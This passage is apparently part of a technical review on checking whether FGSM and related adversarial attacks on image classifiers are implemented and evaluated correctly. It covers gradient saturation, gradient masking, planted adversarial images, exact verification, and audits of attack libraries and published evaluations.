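One more estimate checks all the pixels at once. Moving each pixel by h in the direction of its gradient entry's sign should change the loss by ‖g‖₁ per unit of h, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. In the three-pixel example, this sum is 1.40.

### A linear model with a known answer

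Testing the attack on a linear two-class model can catch a wrong label or a step in the wrong direction, which the finite-difference test misses because it compares a loss with its own gradient. Before clipping, an FGSM step on the linear model should move the score towards the wrong class by exactly ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|, which is 0.525 in the three-pixel example with ε = 0.15.

If the score moves by the right amount in the wrong direction, the code has a sign or label error. The tester should try images of both classes, because some sign errors affect only one. If the score on MNIST moves by only 31% of the expected amount, the code has confused pixel units with normalised units, since the standard deviation of MNIST pixels is 0.3081. Clipping also reduces the movement, but this is not an error.

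### Dropout and batch normalisation

Classifying the same image twice should give the same logits, apart from tiny differences that some graphics processors introduce. If the logits clearly differ, dropout is probably still on.

To check that batch normalisation is not in training mode, the tester should classify an image alone and then in a batch with others. The logits should agree, and the attack should leave the stored averages unchanged. Repeating the same batch would not reveal the error, because in training mode batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and variance and so gives the same logits each time.

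*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) found this mistake in the published test of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues. When Zimmermann's team froze the batch statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. Because they made both changes together, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from each.

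Some defences deliberately use randomness when they classify an image. The attack should average its gradient over many random draws, because switching the randomness off would test a different model. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing one random value and confirming that the attack then succeeds.

### Zero gradients and numerical saturation

The tester should report how many images have a gradient of exactly zero at every pixel, and what share of all gradient entries are zero. A few zero entries are normal, because some pixels may feed only inactive units. If an image's gradient is zero at every pixel, FGSM leaves the image unchanged and so doesn't test the classifier on it.

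Very confident networks can produce such gradients through rounding alone. Croce and Hein split the cross-entropy gradient into two parts:

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, where the sum covers every class i except the true class y

Following the first part lowers the true class's logit, and following the second raises the others. In exact arithmetic, 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other probabilities, but the first part rounds to zero much sooner than the second in 32-bit arithmetic.

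Let m be the margin between the true class's logit and that of a single rival class. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, so it computes p_y as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to 1 once e⁻ᵐ drops below 2⁻²⁴, which happens when m exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. Above that margin, the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the first part is zero.

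The rival's probability stays above zero at larger margins because 32-bit numbers can be very close to zero. They keep full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 87, and reduced precision down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, a margin of about 103. The whole gradient is zero beyond a margin of about 103, or beyond 87 if the hardware replaces the less precise numbers with zero. Averaging the loss over a batch of 128 images lowers both limits by about 5 because it divides every gradient by 128.

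When the margin is between 17 and these limits, the gradient isn't zero but its signs can be wrong. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 0.5 towards the true class and 0.2 towards the rival. Brightening it favours the true class, so the attack should darken it. But once the true class's part of the gradient has vanished, only the rival's weight of 0.2 remains, and the attack brightens the pixel instead. Counting zeros would miss this error, so it helps to also report the share of images with a margin above 17.

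The best-known case of saturation is defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to stop nearly all attacks. The defender trains a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. To classify new images, the defender sets T back to 1, which makes the second network's logits about T times as large as usual.

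*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured the effect of defensive distillation at temperature T = 100. The absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network, and most gradients rounded to zero. In the original tests of the defence on MNIST, raising T from 1 to 100 had cut attack success from 91% to 0.5%. New attacks that used the logits directly succeeded on every image, and the temperature had almost no effect on how large a change the new ℓ2 attack needed (correlation −0.05).

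Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restored the gradients, which was enough to make the L-BFGS attack work. FGSM still failed after the same correction, and the paper could not explain why. A non-zero gradient therefore does not guarantee that a single-step attack will work.

Saturation also occurs in networks without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a ballot paper is marked or blank. This task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 unaltered test images.

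They also worked through the arithmetic for two images from a harder set. The image with a margin of 97.8 had a zero gradient, while the one with a margin of 36.6 had a non-zero gradient. A margin of 97.8 falls in the range of reduced precision, so a program that keeps reduced-precision numbers might have found a tiny gradient for the first image.

With the cross-entropy loss, APGD left the ResNet-20 at 100% accuracy even when ε was 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other image. When Mahmood and colleagues used the difference between the two logits as the loss, accuracy fell to 0%. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 100% with both losses.

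Other remedies keep the cross-entropy loss but change its inputs. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that aiming at the second most likely class generally worked better than dividing the logits by a constant. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logits separately for each image so that the margin has a chosen value t. With two classes, its bound on the rounding error is smallest when t/(1 + eᵗ) is largest, which happens at t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, where this expression is within 4% of its maximum.

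### Noise, larger budgets and more steps

Once the code passes, the tester compares FGSM with random noise of the same size, made by adding or subtracting ε at random for each pixel. At the usual small budgets, the noise should barely lower accuracy, while FGSM should lower it much more. If FGSM does no better than noise, its gradient signs carry no useful information. Saturation could be the cause, or the code may have applied one image's gradient to another.

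A more demanding version of this check tries many random noise patterns on each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) suggests 100,000 or more. If random search finds adversarial images where an iterative attack found none, the iterative attack needs improving. The same result is less worrying for FGSM, which tries only one altered version of each image.

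Accuracy should also fall as ε grows. One-step attacks can be an exception because they can overshoot, as the ImageNet results for the least-likely-class step show. Carlini and colleagues treat any drop in attack success at a larger ε as a likely flaw, which is too strict for these attacks. The effect disappears if an image counts as fooled when the attack succeeds at that ε or any smaller one.

If accuracy rises as ε grows under an iterative attack, that is a much stronger warning that the attack is failing. Mahmood and colleagues trained a second ResNet-20 on more varied ballot marks. Its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at ε = 16/255. When APGD used the logit difference as the loss instead, accuracy was zero at both values of ε.

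At the same ε, an iterative attack should fool the classifier on at least as many images as FGSM does. If it doesn't, the step size may be wrong, or the attack may be stuck at a poor local maximum. Plotting the loss after each step helps to tell these apart. The loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps up and down, a smaller step may help. Comparing the two attacks image by image is also useful, because an average can hide images on which only FGSM succeeds.

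Once an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should barely change its success rate. Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, each one grey level in size.

With a very large budget, the tester can predict the result of an attack without knowing anything about the network. At ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same mid-grey rectangle. The classifier gives that rectangle a single label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a perfect attack can be no more than 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should be zero. An iterative attack that leaves accuracy well above these values has failed, whatever the defence. Accuracy under FGSM need not fall exactly to these values, because the method's single step isn't directed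 towards grey or another image, but it usually falls close to chance as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

### White-box attacks against transfer

An attack that uses a network's own gradients should fool it more often than images made on another network. An undefended network with the same architecture and training data is a good source of images for this comparison. If the other network's images fool the target more often, the most likely cause is gradient masking, as in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on images from a one-step attack.

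Attacks that use only the network's outputs, not its gradients, provide a similar check and should also do worse than the white-box attack. They are less informative for defences that use randomness, because such defences can defeat them too.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and the cascade training of Na and colleagues kept 15% at ε = 0.015.

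One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.57 becomes five ones followed by five zeros, and so does almost any other value between 0.5 and 0.6. Small changes in brightness usually leave the row unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A finite-difference estimate with a small h would also be zero, so comparing it with backpropagation would miss the problem, but counting the zero gradients would reveal it.

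Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding on the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at ε = 0.031.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned many of these warning signs into automatic measurements. They defined six indicators and matched each with a remedy:

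| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program returns an error | Approximate the faulty layer on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random shifts change the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that fails | Return the best image found |
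| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps, the best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more steps or another step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified substitute but not the full model | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

The first two indicators are checked before the attack and need only about ten images. The next three use the results of the attack, and the last is for attacks that fail without triggering any of the others. Silent success and incomplete optimisation apply only to iterative attacks. The PGD code in four popular libraries could cause silent success because it returned the last image instead of the best one.

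Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, with 100 test images for each. At least one indicator fired for every original test. Accuracy under attack fell sharply after they applied the remedies:

| Defence | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the input | 32% | 0% |
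| An ensemble of deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% |
| A detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with transferred images | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a class for suspicious images | 75% | 3% |

(The text of the paper gives the repaired JPEG figure as 0.01%, but one image in 100 is 1%, which is what the paper's own table implies.)

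No indicator fired for an undefended network with 0% accuracy under PGD or for an adversarially trained one with 48%, but two sound tests are too few to measure how often the indicators raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because researchers already knew that the original tests were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known failures.

The results also show that changing the loss doesn't always improve an attack. Against distillation, APGD left accuracy at 99% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to 0% with the DLR loss. Against the detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, APGD reduced accuracy to 3% with cross-entropy but left it at 68% with DLR.

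In a further test on six published robust models, the unconstrained attack failed on two to ten of the ten images tried for each model. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. An attack that gets stuck with an unlimited budget clearly needs improvement, but we can't tell from that failure how many images it missed at ε = 8/255.

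### Planted adversarial images

When an attack finds no adversarial example, it is easier to judge if the tester knows that one exists. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore change the network's last layer so that every test image has at least one adversarial version within the perturbation budget.

For each test image, their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and others exactly at distance ε.
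2. Run all the points through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points, which count as the original class, from the outer ones. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new two-class network with the method under test, and separately with about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries.

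The outer points are guaranteed to be adversarial images, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. At that setting, the attack should still succeed much more often than random guessing; otherwise, the test is too easy.

They applied the test to the original attacks on 13 published defences, and 11 of the attacks failed. The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found a planted image only 4% of the time. After the repairs to batch normalisation and the number of steps, it succeeded every time. The original attack on another defence, which uses a detector, scored 26% and 63% on the two versions of the test. A new attack scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

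Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack used the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted network makes no mistakes on the original images, so the two labels are always the same and the test can't detect the error. Skipping images that the network already misclassifies, as Inkawhich's tutorial does, avoids the problem. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

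Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. A low score means the attack probably misses some adversarial images, so the defence's true accuracy may be even lower than measured.

### Exact answers on small networks

If a network is small enough, a solver can determine whether any adversarial image exists within the budget. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this by rewriting the network as a set of linear inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

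Take a ReLU with input s and output r, and suppose s can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

r ≤ s − l(1 − a), r ≥ s, r ≤ u·a, r ≥ 0

The inequalities force r to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1, which reproduces the ReLU exactly. The solver then searches the permitted box for an image for which the network scores a wrong class higher than the true one. It either finds such an image or proves that none exists.

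Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of cases, but most ReLUs don't need one because they stay on or off throughout the box of allowed inputs. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per image could switch at ε = 0.1, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. In a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, 546 ReLUs per image could switch. The solver took an average of 136 seconds per image and ran out of time on some.

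Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results for four networks of the same architecture, each trained for a different budget. The last column follows from their error rates and excludes images that the network misclassified without an attack:

| ε (0 to 1) | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
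| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD came within 0.3 points of the exact error at ε = 0.1 but fell almost ten points short at ε = 0.4. It was most likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial version was nearly as far away as the budget allowed. Because each row uses a different network, the gap may have grown partly because training at larger budgets changed the networks.

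An exact result can also reveal errors that make an attack look too strong, and it does so more directly than a comparison between two attacks. If FGSM appears to fool the network on an image that the solver has proved safe, the attack code has probably exceeded the budget, left the valid pixel range or processed the image differently from the solver.

The method has clear limits. Even for the small networks, checking the full MNIST test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs, which had been trained in a way that made it easier to verify.

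### What the tests cannot rule out

An attack can pass every test and still miss adversarial images on the network being evaluated, because exact answers are available only for small networks and the other tests check for known kinds of failure. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow those guidelines could overstate robustness.

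A new defence may need an attack designed specifically for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes such attacks on thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers read the paper and code for possible weaknesses, wrote a loss that gradient steps could improve, and revised the attack after each attempt. This work depended on understanding each defence, so a fixed list of tests can't replace it.

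FGSM is a weak test of robustness even when the code is correct, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack in an evaluation. A proof of robustness from an exact solver is limited too, since it covers only the images tested and the permitted pixel changes. It doesn't rule out errors on rotated copies of those images.

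## What independent reproductions found

Someone who doubts a published attack result can check it in three ways, which test different things: re-running the original code, reimplementing the attack from its description, or trying the attack on a different network.

Re-running the original code on the same weights and images can confirm that the code produces the published figure. It does not expose a programming mistake, because the second run repeats it. Writing the attack again and applying it to the same weights can expose one, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. If the two programs give different results, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out which takes more work.

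Repeating an FGSM experiment on a new network tests whether the claim holds more widely. It can't confirm the original figure, because another network would give a different figure even if everyone's code were correct. Most repetitions change both the code and the network, so a gap between the old and new figures could come from either.

### The PyTorch tutorial

Inkawhich's tutorial is the easiest reproduction to check, because the code, weights and output are all public. The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, then two fully connected layers. The script attacks the MNIST test set at seven perturbation budgets, with pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, and the run took about two and a half minutes.

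| ε | Digits classified correctly, of 10,000 | Accuracy | Attack success, over the 9,873 digits originally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,873 | 98.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 9,630 | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 9,059 | 90.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.15 | 7,793 | 77.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.2 | 5,579 | 55.8% | 43.5% |
| 0.25 | 3,254 | 32.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,654 | 16.5% | 83.2% |

At ε = 0.25, the tutorial's network has an error rate of 67.5%, compared with the 89.4% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for their maxout network. With 10,000 digits the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain the gap, but differences between the networks can. Goodfellow and colleagues' softmax model had an error rate of 99.9% at the same ε, ten points above their maxout network. At ε = 0.3, the tutorial's network gets 83.5% of the digits wrong, while the undefended network of Mądry and colleagues got 93.6% wrong.

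The tutorial therefore confirms the main claim, that one small step makes an ordinary network misread most digits that people can still read. It provides little evidence about whether the 89.4% figure for the maxout network was right. Checking that figure would require attacking the original weights or training the same network again.

Another published output of the tutorial gives 27.2% at ε = 0.25, about five points below the current figure. FGSM is deterministic once dropout is off, and both runs used the same test digits, so the weights probably differ. Anyone re-running the tutorial should check which weights they have downloaded before looking for a bug.

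The text around the table is also out of date. Inkawhich writes that accuracy at ε = 0.05 is about 4% lower than with no attack, falls by 25% between 0.15 and 0.2, and reaches the level of random guessing between 0.25 and 0.3. In the current table, the two drops are 2.4 and 22.1 points, and accuracy at 0.3 is 16.5%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. An older version of the tutorial, with a smaller network, contains the same sentences, so they evidently describe earlier results. A reader who compared a new run with the text would wrongly suspect a fault.

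### The correction of June 2023

The older version of Inkawhich's tutorial mistakenly tested the network on unnormalised pixels from 0 to 1, although PyTorch's example code had trained it on normalised images. In training, black was −0.42 and white was 2.82, but in the tutorial they were 0 and 1. On the training scale, those values correspond to brightnesses of 0.13 and 0.44, so the network was in effect tested on pale grey digits on dark grey.

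The attack code was consistent with this mistake. It added ε and clipped on the 0-to-1 scale, so the perturbation stayed within its limit. The old results therefore came from a working attack on a network that was given washed-out digits.

The obvious repair is to normalise the test images and change nothing else. The contributor who corrected the tutorial in June 2023 found that this left accuracy under attack at 98 to 99%. The network now looked almost perfectly robust, and the reason was the clipping. The code was adding ε to normalised values and then forcing the result into the range from 0 to 1, where neither black nor white lies. At the tutorial's largest budget, three pixels would change as follows:

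| Original brightness | Normalised value | After a step of 0.3 down or up | After clipping to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | −0.42 | −0.72 or −0.12 | 0 in both cases |
| 0.3 (grey) | 0.55 | 0.25 or 0.85 | 0.25 or 0.85 |
| 1 (white) | 2.82 | 2.52 or 3.12 | 1 in both cases |

At ε = 0.3, a black pixel ends at 0 and a white pixel at 1, whichever direction the attack moves them. The perturbation affects a black pixel's final value only if ε is above 0.42, and a white pixel's only if ε is above 1.82. At 0.3, it affects only pixels with a brightness between about 0.04 and 0.53, which in MNIST lie mostly along the edges of the pen strokes. Even there, a step of 0.3 in normalised units changes the brightness by only 0.09.

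The clipping also produces the same washed-out digits as the older code. The network classified 98 to 99% of them correctly, so a test without an attack would have looked normal and the original mistake could go unnoticed.

The corrected code clips on the 0-to-1 scale. Checking the pixel limits would have revealed the failed repair immediately. The contributor also had the advantage of knowing roughly how FGSM affects an undefended MNIST network. Someone testing a new defence would not know what result to expect and might have published the 98% figure.

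### Smaller re-implementations and a missing sign

Many other re-implementations leave out too much to serve as evidence. TensorFlow's FGSM tutorial attacks a single photograph of a dog, so it gives no accuracy over a test set. An MNIST program on GitHub reports a fall in accuracy from 97% to 14%, close to the PyTorch tutorial's 16.5% at ε = 0.3. Without the program's full settings, the similarity may be a coincidence, since a smaller ε on a weaker network could give the same result.

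Attack libraries are meant to solve this problem by giving everyone the same code. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe one of the earliest, CleverHans, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. They point out that high accuracy under attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the version of the attack was weak, and they offer the library's attacks as a standard.

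Their formula for FGSM, however, has no sign function in it:

x* = x + ε · ∇ₓJ

This formula gives the raw-gradient step. In the three-pixel example, with ε = 0.15, that step lowers the score from 0.4 only to 0.084 and leaves the label unchanged, whereas the sign step flips it. A programmer who worked from this formula alone would implement a much weaker attack and call it FGSM. Later tests of the library suggest that the software does not share the report's misprint.

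Papernot and colleagues also say that users should report the library's version number, the attack and all of its settings. The developers raise the first part of the version number whenever a bug fix changes benchmark results, so results from versions 2 and 3, for example, may not be comparable. The library doesn't supply test images or preprocessing, so users have to describe those too. The sample sentence in the report gives a version, an ε of 0.3 and an accuracy of 97.9%, but it omits the dataset and the pixel scale, which can determine the result, as the PyTorch correction shows.

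The CleverHans technical report goes too far in saying that with the library "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Correct code rules out a faulty attack implementation as the reason for a high score, but gradient masking can still produce a high score for a model that isn't robust.

### The DeepSec audit

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published a much larger re-implementation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Their platform, DeepSec, covered 16 attacks and 13 defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant flaw in each.

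The four attacks were weaker on MNIST than they should have been. One of them, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), changes a limited number of influential pixels instead of changing every pixel slightly.

| Attack | Success in DeepSec | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Attack rewritten, same network |
| JSMA, 10% of pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, same network |
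| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The first two comparisons are more convincing because each uses a single network, while the figures for BIM and PGD come from different networks. An iterative attack with such a large budget should still succeed on nearly every digit. But a shortfall alone doesn't identify the mistake, as the unexplained results for BIM on Inception v3 show.

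Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the published 30.4% is an ordinary result for that code, and Ling and colleagues had reported their program's output accurately. The rewritten attack's 66% on the same network is nearly five standard deviations above that average, so DeepSec's attack was only about half as strong as it should have been. Re-running the original code would have seemed to confirm the published result without revealing this weakness.

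The 6.8-point spread is a sign of a problem, because FGSM should give the same result every time on fixed weights and images. Even if each run drew 1,000 new test images, chance would change the result by only about 1.5 points. Dropout left on by mistake wouldn't explain the spread either if it acted on each image separately, because its effects would largely average out. Something that affected many images at once must have changed between runs, but Carlini doesn't identify what.

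An unfinished draft by Carlini describes how to tell a fault in the attack from a fault in the network. DeepSec used PyTorch, while CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow. The comparison went through these steps:

1. Copy DeepSec's trained weights into a TensorFlow version of the same network.
2. Classify every training and test image with both versions, and check that the predictions and the confidence agree. They agreed on all of them.
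3. Make adversarial images on the TensorFlow version with CleverHans. They fooled it 61% of the time.
4. Save those images and give them to the original PyTorch network. They fooled it 61% of the time as well.

The last step matters most because it shows that images that could fool DeepSec's network existed within the budget and that DeepSec's FGSM had failed to find many of them. The final critique gives 66%, from a re-implementation, and doesn't explain the difference from the draft's 61%. Both figures are about twice what DeepSec reported.

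In the same draft, Carlini treated the difference between the published 30.4% and the 38.3% from a rerun as statistically significant. The 16 later runs showed that two runs of this code could easily differ by that much. A single rerun can make a faithful report look wrong if nobody knows how much results vary between runs.

DeepSec's JSMA code gave 72.3% on a rerun, near the published 76%, while CleverHans's reached 95%. The two programs also produced substantially different images when they attacked an all-black image with each digit in turn as the target. A simple, fixed input like this is a good way to compare two programs because it shows directly where they differ.

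### Flaws that correct code would not have fixed

Most of the critique concerns the design of the experiments. Ling and colleagues made their adversarial images on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. They called this a white-box test, but it measured transfer. A defence can do well on such a test just by changing the network enough that images made for another network no longer fool it.

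One comparison made a weak attack look strong. DeepSec gives the one-step attack towards the least likely class a 39% success rate against a network after PGD training, and the iterative version of the same attack only 16.3%. But Ling and colleagues passed on only those images that had already fooled the undefended network. The one-step attack had produced 134 of these from 1,000 attempts, while the iterative attack had succeeded all 1,000 times. In numbers of images, the iterative attack fooled the defended network 163 times and the one-step attack about 52 times. (Some of the other 866 one-step images might also have fooled it, but DeepSec didn't test them.)

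Carlini found two further problems with the perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, DeepSec used ε = 0.1 and 0.2, which are three and six times the usual limit, and some tests went up to 0.6, enough to turn any image plain grey. On MNIST, the attacker did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. The draft attributes this kind of drop to FGSM, whose single step can overshoot. If so, the anomaly reflects a poor choice of attack and isn't necessarily another bug.

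The faulty defence was PGD training. DeepSec mixed clean images into the training loss, used a small network and trained for 20 epochs, whereas Mądry and colleagues had trained a large network on adversarial images alone for 83 epochs. None of these choices is a programming error, and Goodfellow and colleagues had also mixed in clean images, but together the differences make a different method from the one DeepSec claimed to test. They may also explain why DeepSec ranked simpler adversarial training above PGD training, contrary to earlier results.

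In DeepSec, Ling and colleagues scored each defence by averaging the success rates of many attacks, mixing those under the max norm, ℓ2 and ℓ0. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the relevant figure is the defence's lowest accuracy under any permitted attack. Carlini advises disregarding DeepSec's main tables except as evidence about transfer.

### The same attack in several libraries

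*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) bears on whether DeepSec's FGSM was an isolated failure or many libraries contain weak versions of standard attacks. It compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. The tests used five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, all but two of them with some defence. Each implementation ran with its default settings and could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

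The measure, called optimality, depends on how small a perturbation each attack needs. FGSM and BIM work with a fixed ε, so the test program searches for the smallest ε that succeeds. It starts at one grey level and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has both a failure and a success, it narrows the gap between those two ε values. The best known answer for each image is the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found.

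The score then compares areas under curves of accuracy against ε. Let ρ be the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best known answers bring accuracy to zero. Then

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve. (The printed equation writes ρ(ε₀) for the clean accuracy, although the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) Suppose there are two images, both classified correctly at first, and their best known perturbations are 2 and 8 grey levels. An attack that needs 4 and 8 levels has an area of 6, compared with 5 for the best curve and 8 for no attack at all. Its optimality is (8 − 6)/(8 − 5), or 67%.

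These are the average scores on the CIFAR-10 networks under the max norm. Some of them are averages of the separate results for each network.

| Implementation | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors' code | not tested | not tested | 97.5% |
| AdvLib | not tested | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| Foolbox | 62.9% | 91.2% | not tested |
| TorchAttacks | 62.9% | 89.4% | failed in batches |
| DeepRobust | 62.9% | 89.1% | not tested |
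| ART | 62.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| CleverHans | 62.9% | not tested | not tested |

On each of the five networks, all five versions of FGSM have the same optimality and the same success rate to one decimal place. This is the best independent confirmation of the method in practice, because the networks and images stayed the same while the code changed. It also suggests that CleverHans does take the sign, despite the printed formula, since a raw-gradient step would almost certainly have given different scores.

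FGSM's optimality depends far more on the network than on the library here, ranging from 51.8% on one defended network to 84.1% on another. Its average is low because the method takes a single step, which usually needs a larger ε than repeated steps do. Foolbox's version of BIM scored 94.6%. FGSM's 97.6% success rate in the same tables is consistent with its low optimality because that rate allows a perturbation of any size. It is therefore not comparable with a success rate at ε = 8/255.

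Results for iterative attacks can vary more between libraries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD scored 96.9% in AdvLib and 77.4% in ART. PGD needs a step size and a number of steps, and the libraries have different defaults, so a gap like this needn't mean that either library is wrong.

### Why one attack scored 90.9% and 26%

The most striking gap was in APGD under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of all the pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the inventors' code had an optimality of 90.9%, compared with 26% for ART's version. Under the max norm, the inventors' code had 97.5% and ART's had 77.5%.

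Cinà and colleagues found in the code that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the inventors' version uses one. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes allowed before the search can reach small values of ε. ART's code might do as well as the original if it were allowed more passes. The 26% reflects default settings that suit the test poorly, which is still a practical problem for anyone who uses those defaults with limited computation.

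The inventors' code can perform worse than a reimplementation. On ImageNet under the max norm, it scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss, but they didn't swap the losses to test whether this caused the gap.

A later summary in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib. But the scores for the individual networks support the original account, since they average about 91% for the inventors' code and 81% for AdvLib.

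TorchAttacks' APGD had a flaw more serious than any default setting. When it received images in batches, it made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, presumably the share of images the network misclassified without any attack. Given one image at a time, the same code succeeded about 98.5% of the time, close to the rate of the inventors' version. A researcher who tested the attack on single images and then ran the full evaluation in batches would have measured only the network's clean accuracy.

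This case also reveals a weakness in AttackBench. Its tables give the inactive APGD an optimality of 66% on the undefended network, above FGSM's 56.2%, even though an attack that changes nothing should score zero by AttackBench's own definition. Scores for implementations that rarely succeed are therefore unreliable, and readers should check the success rate and the number of backward passes first. The FGSM results are less vulnerable to this problem because FGSM eventually succeeded on at least 91.7% of images for every CIFAR-10 network.

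Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that crashed the program. In TorchAttacks, for example, DeepFool could stop with an error when processing images in a batch. These crashes waste time, but they can't make a classifier look robust.

### Reproduction by AI agents

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce results from 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025. The papers cover machine learning in general, not gradient-sign attacks in particular. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, set a tolerance and limited the agent's computing time.

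They grouped the papers by what the original researchers had released:

| Released material | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
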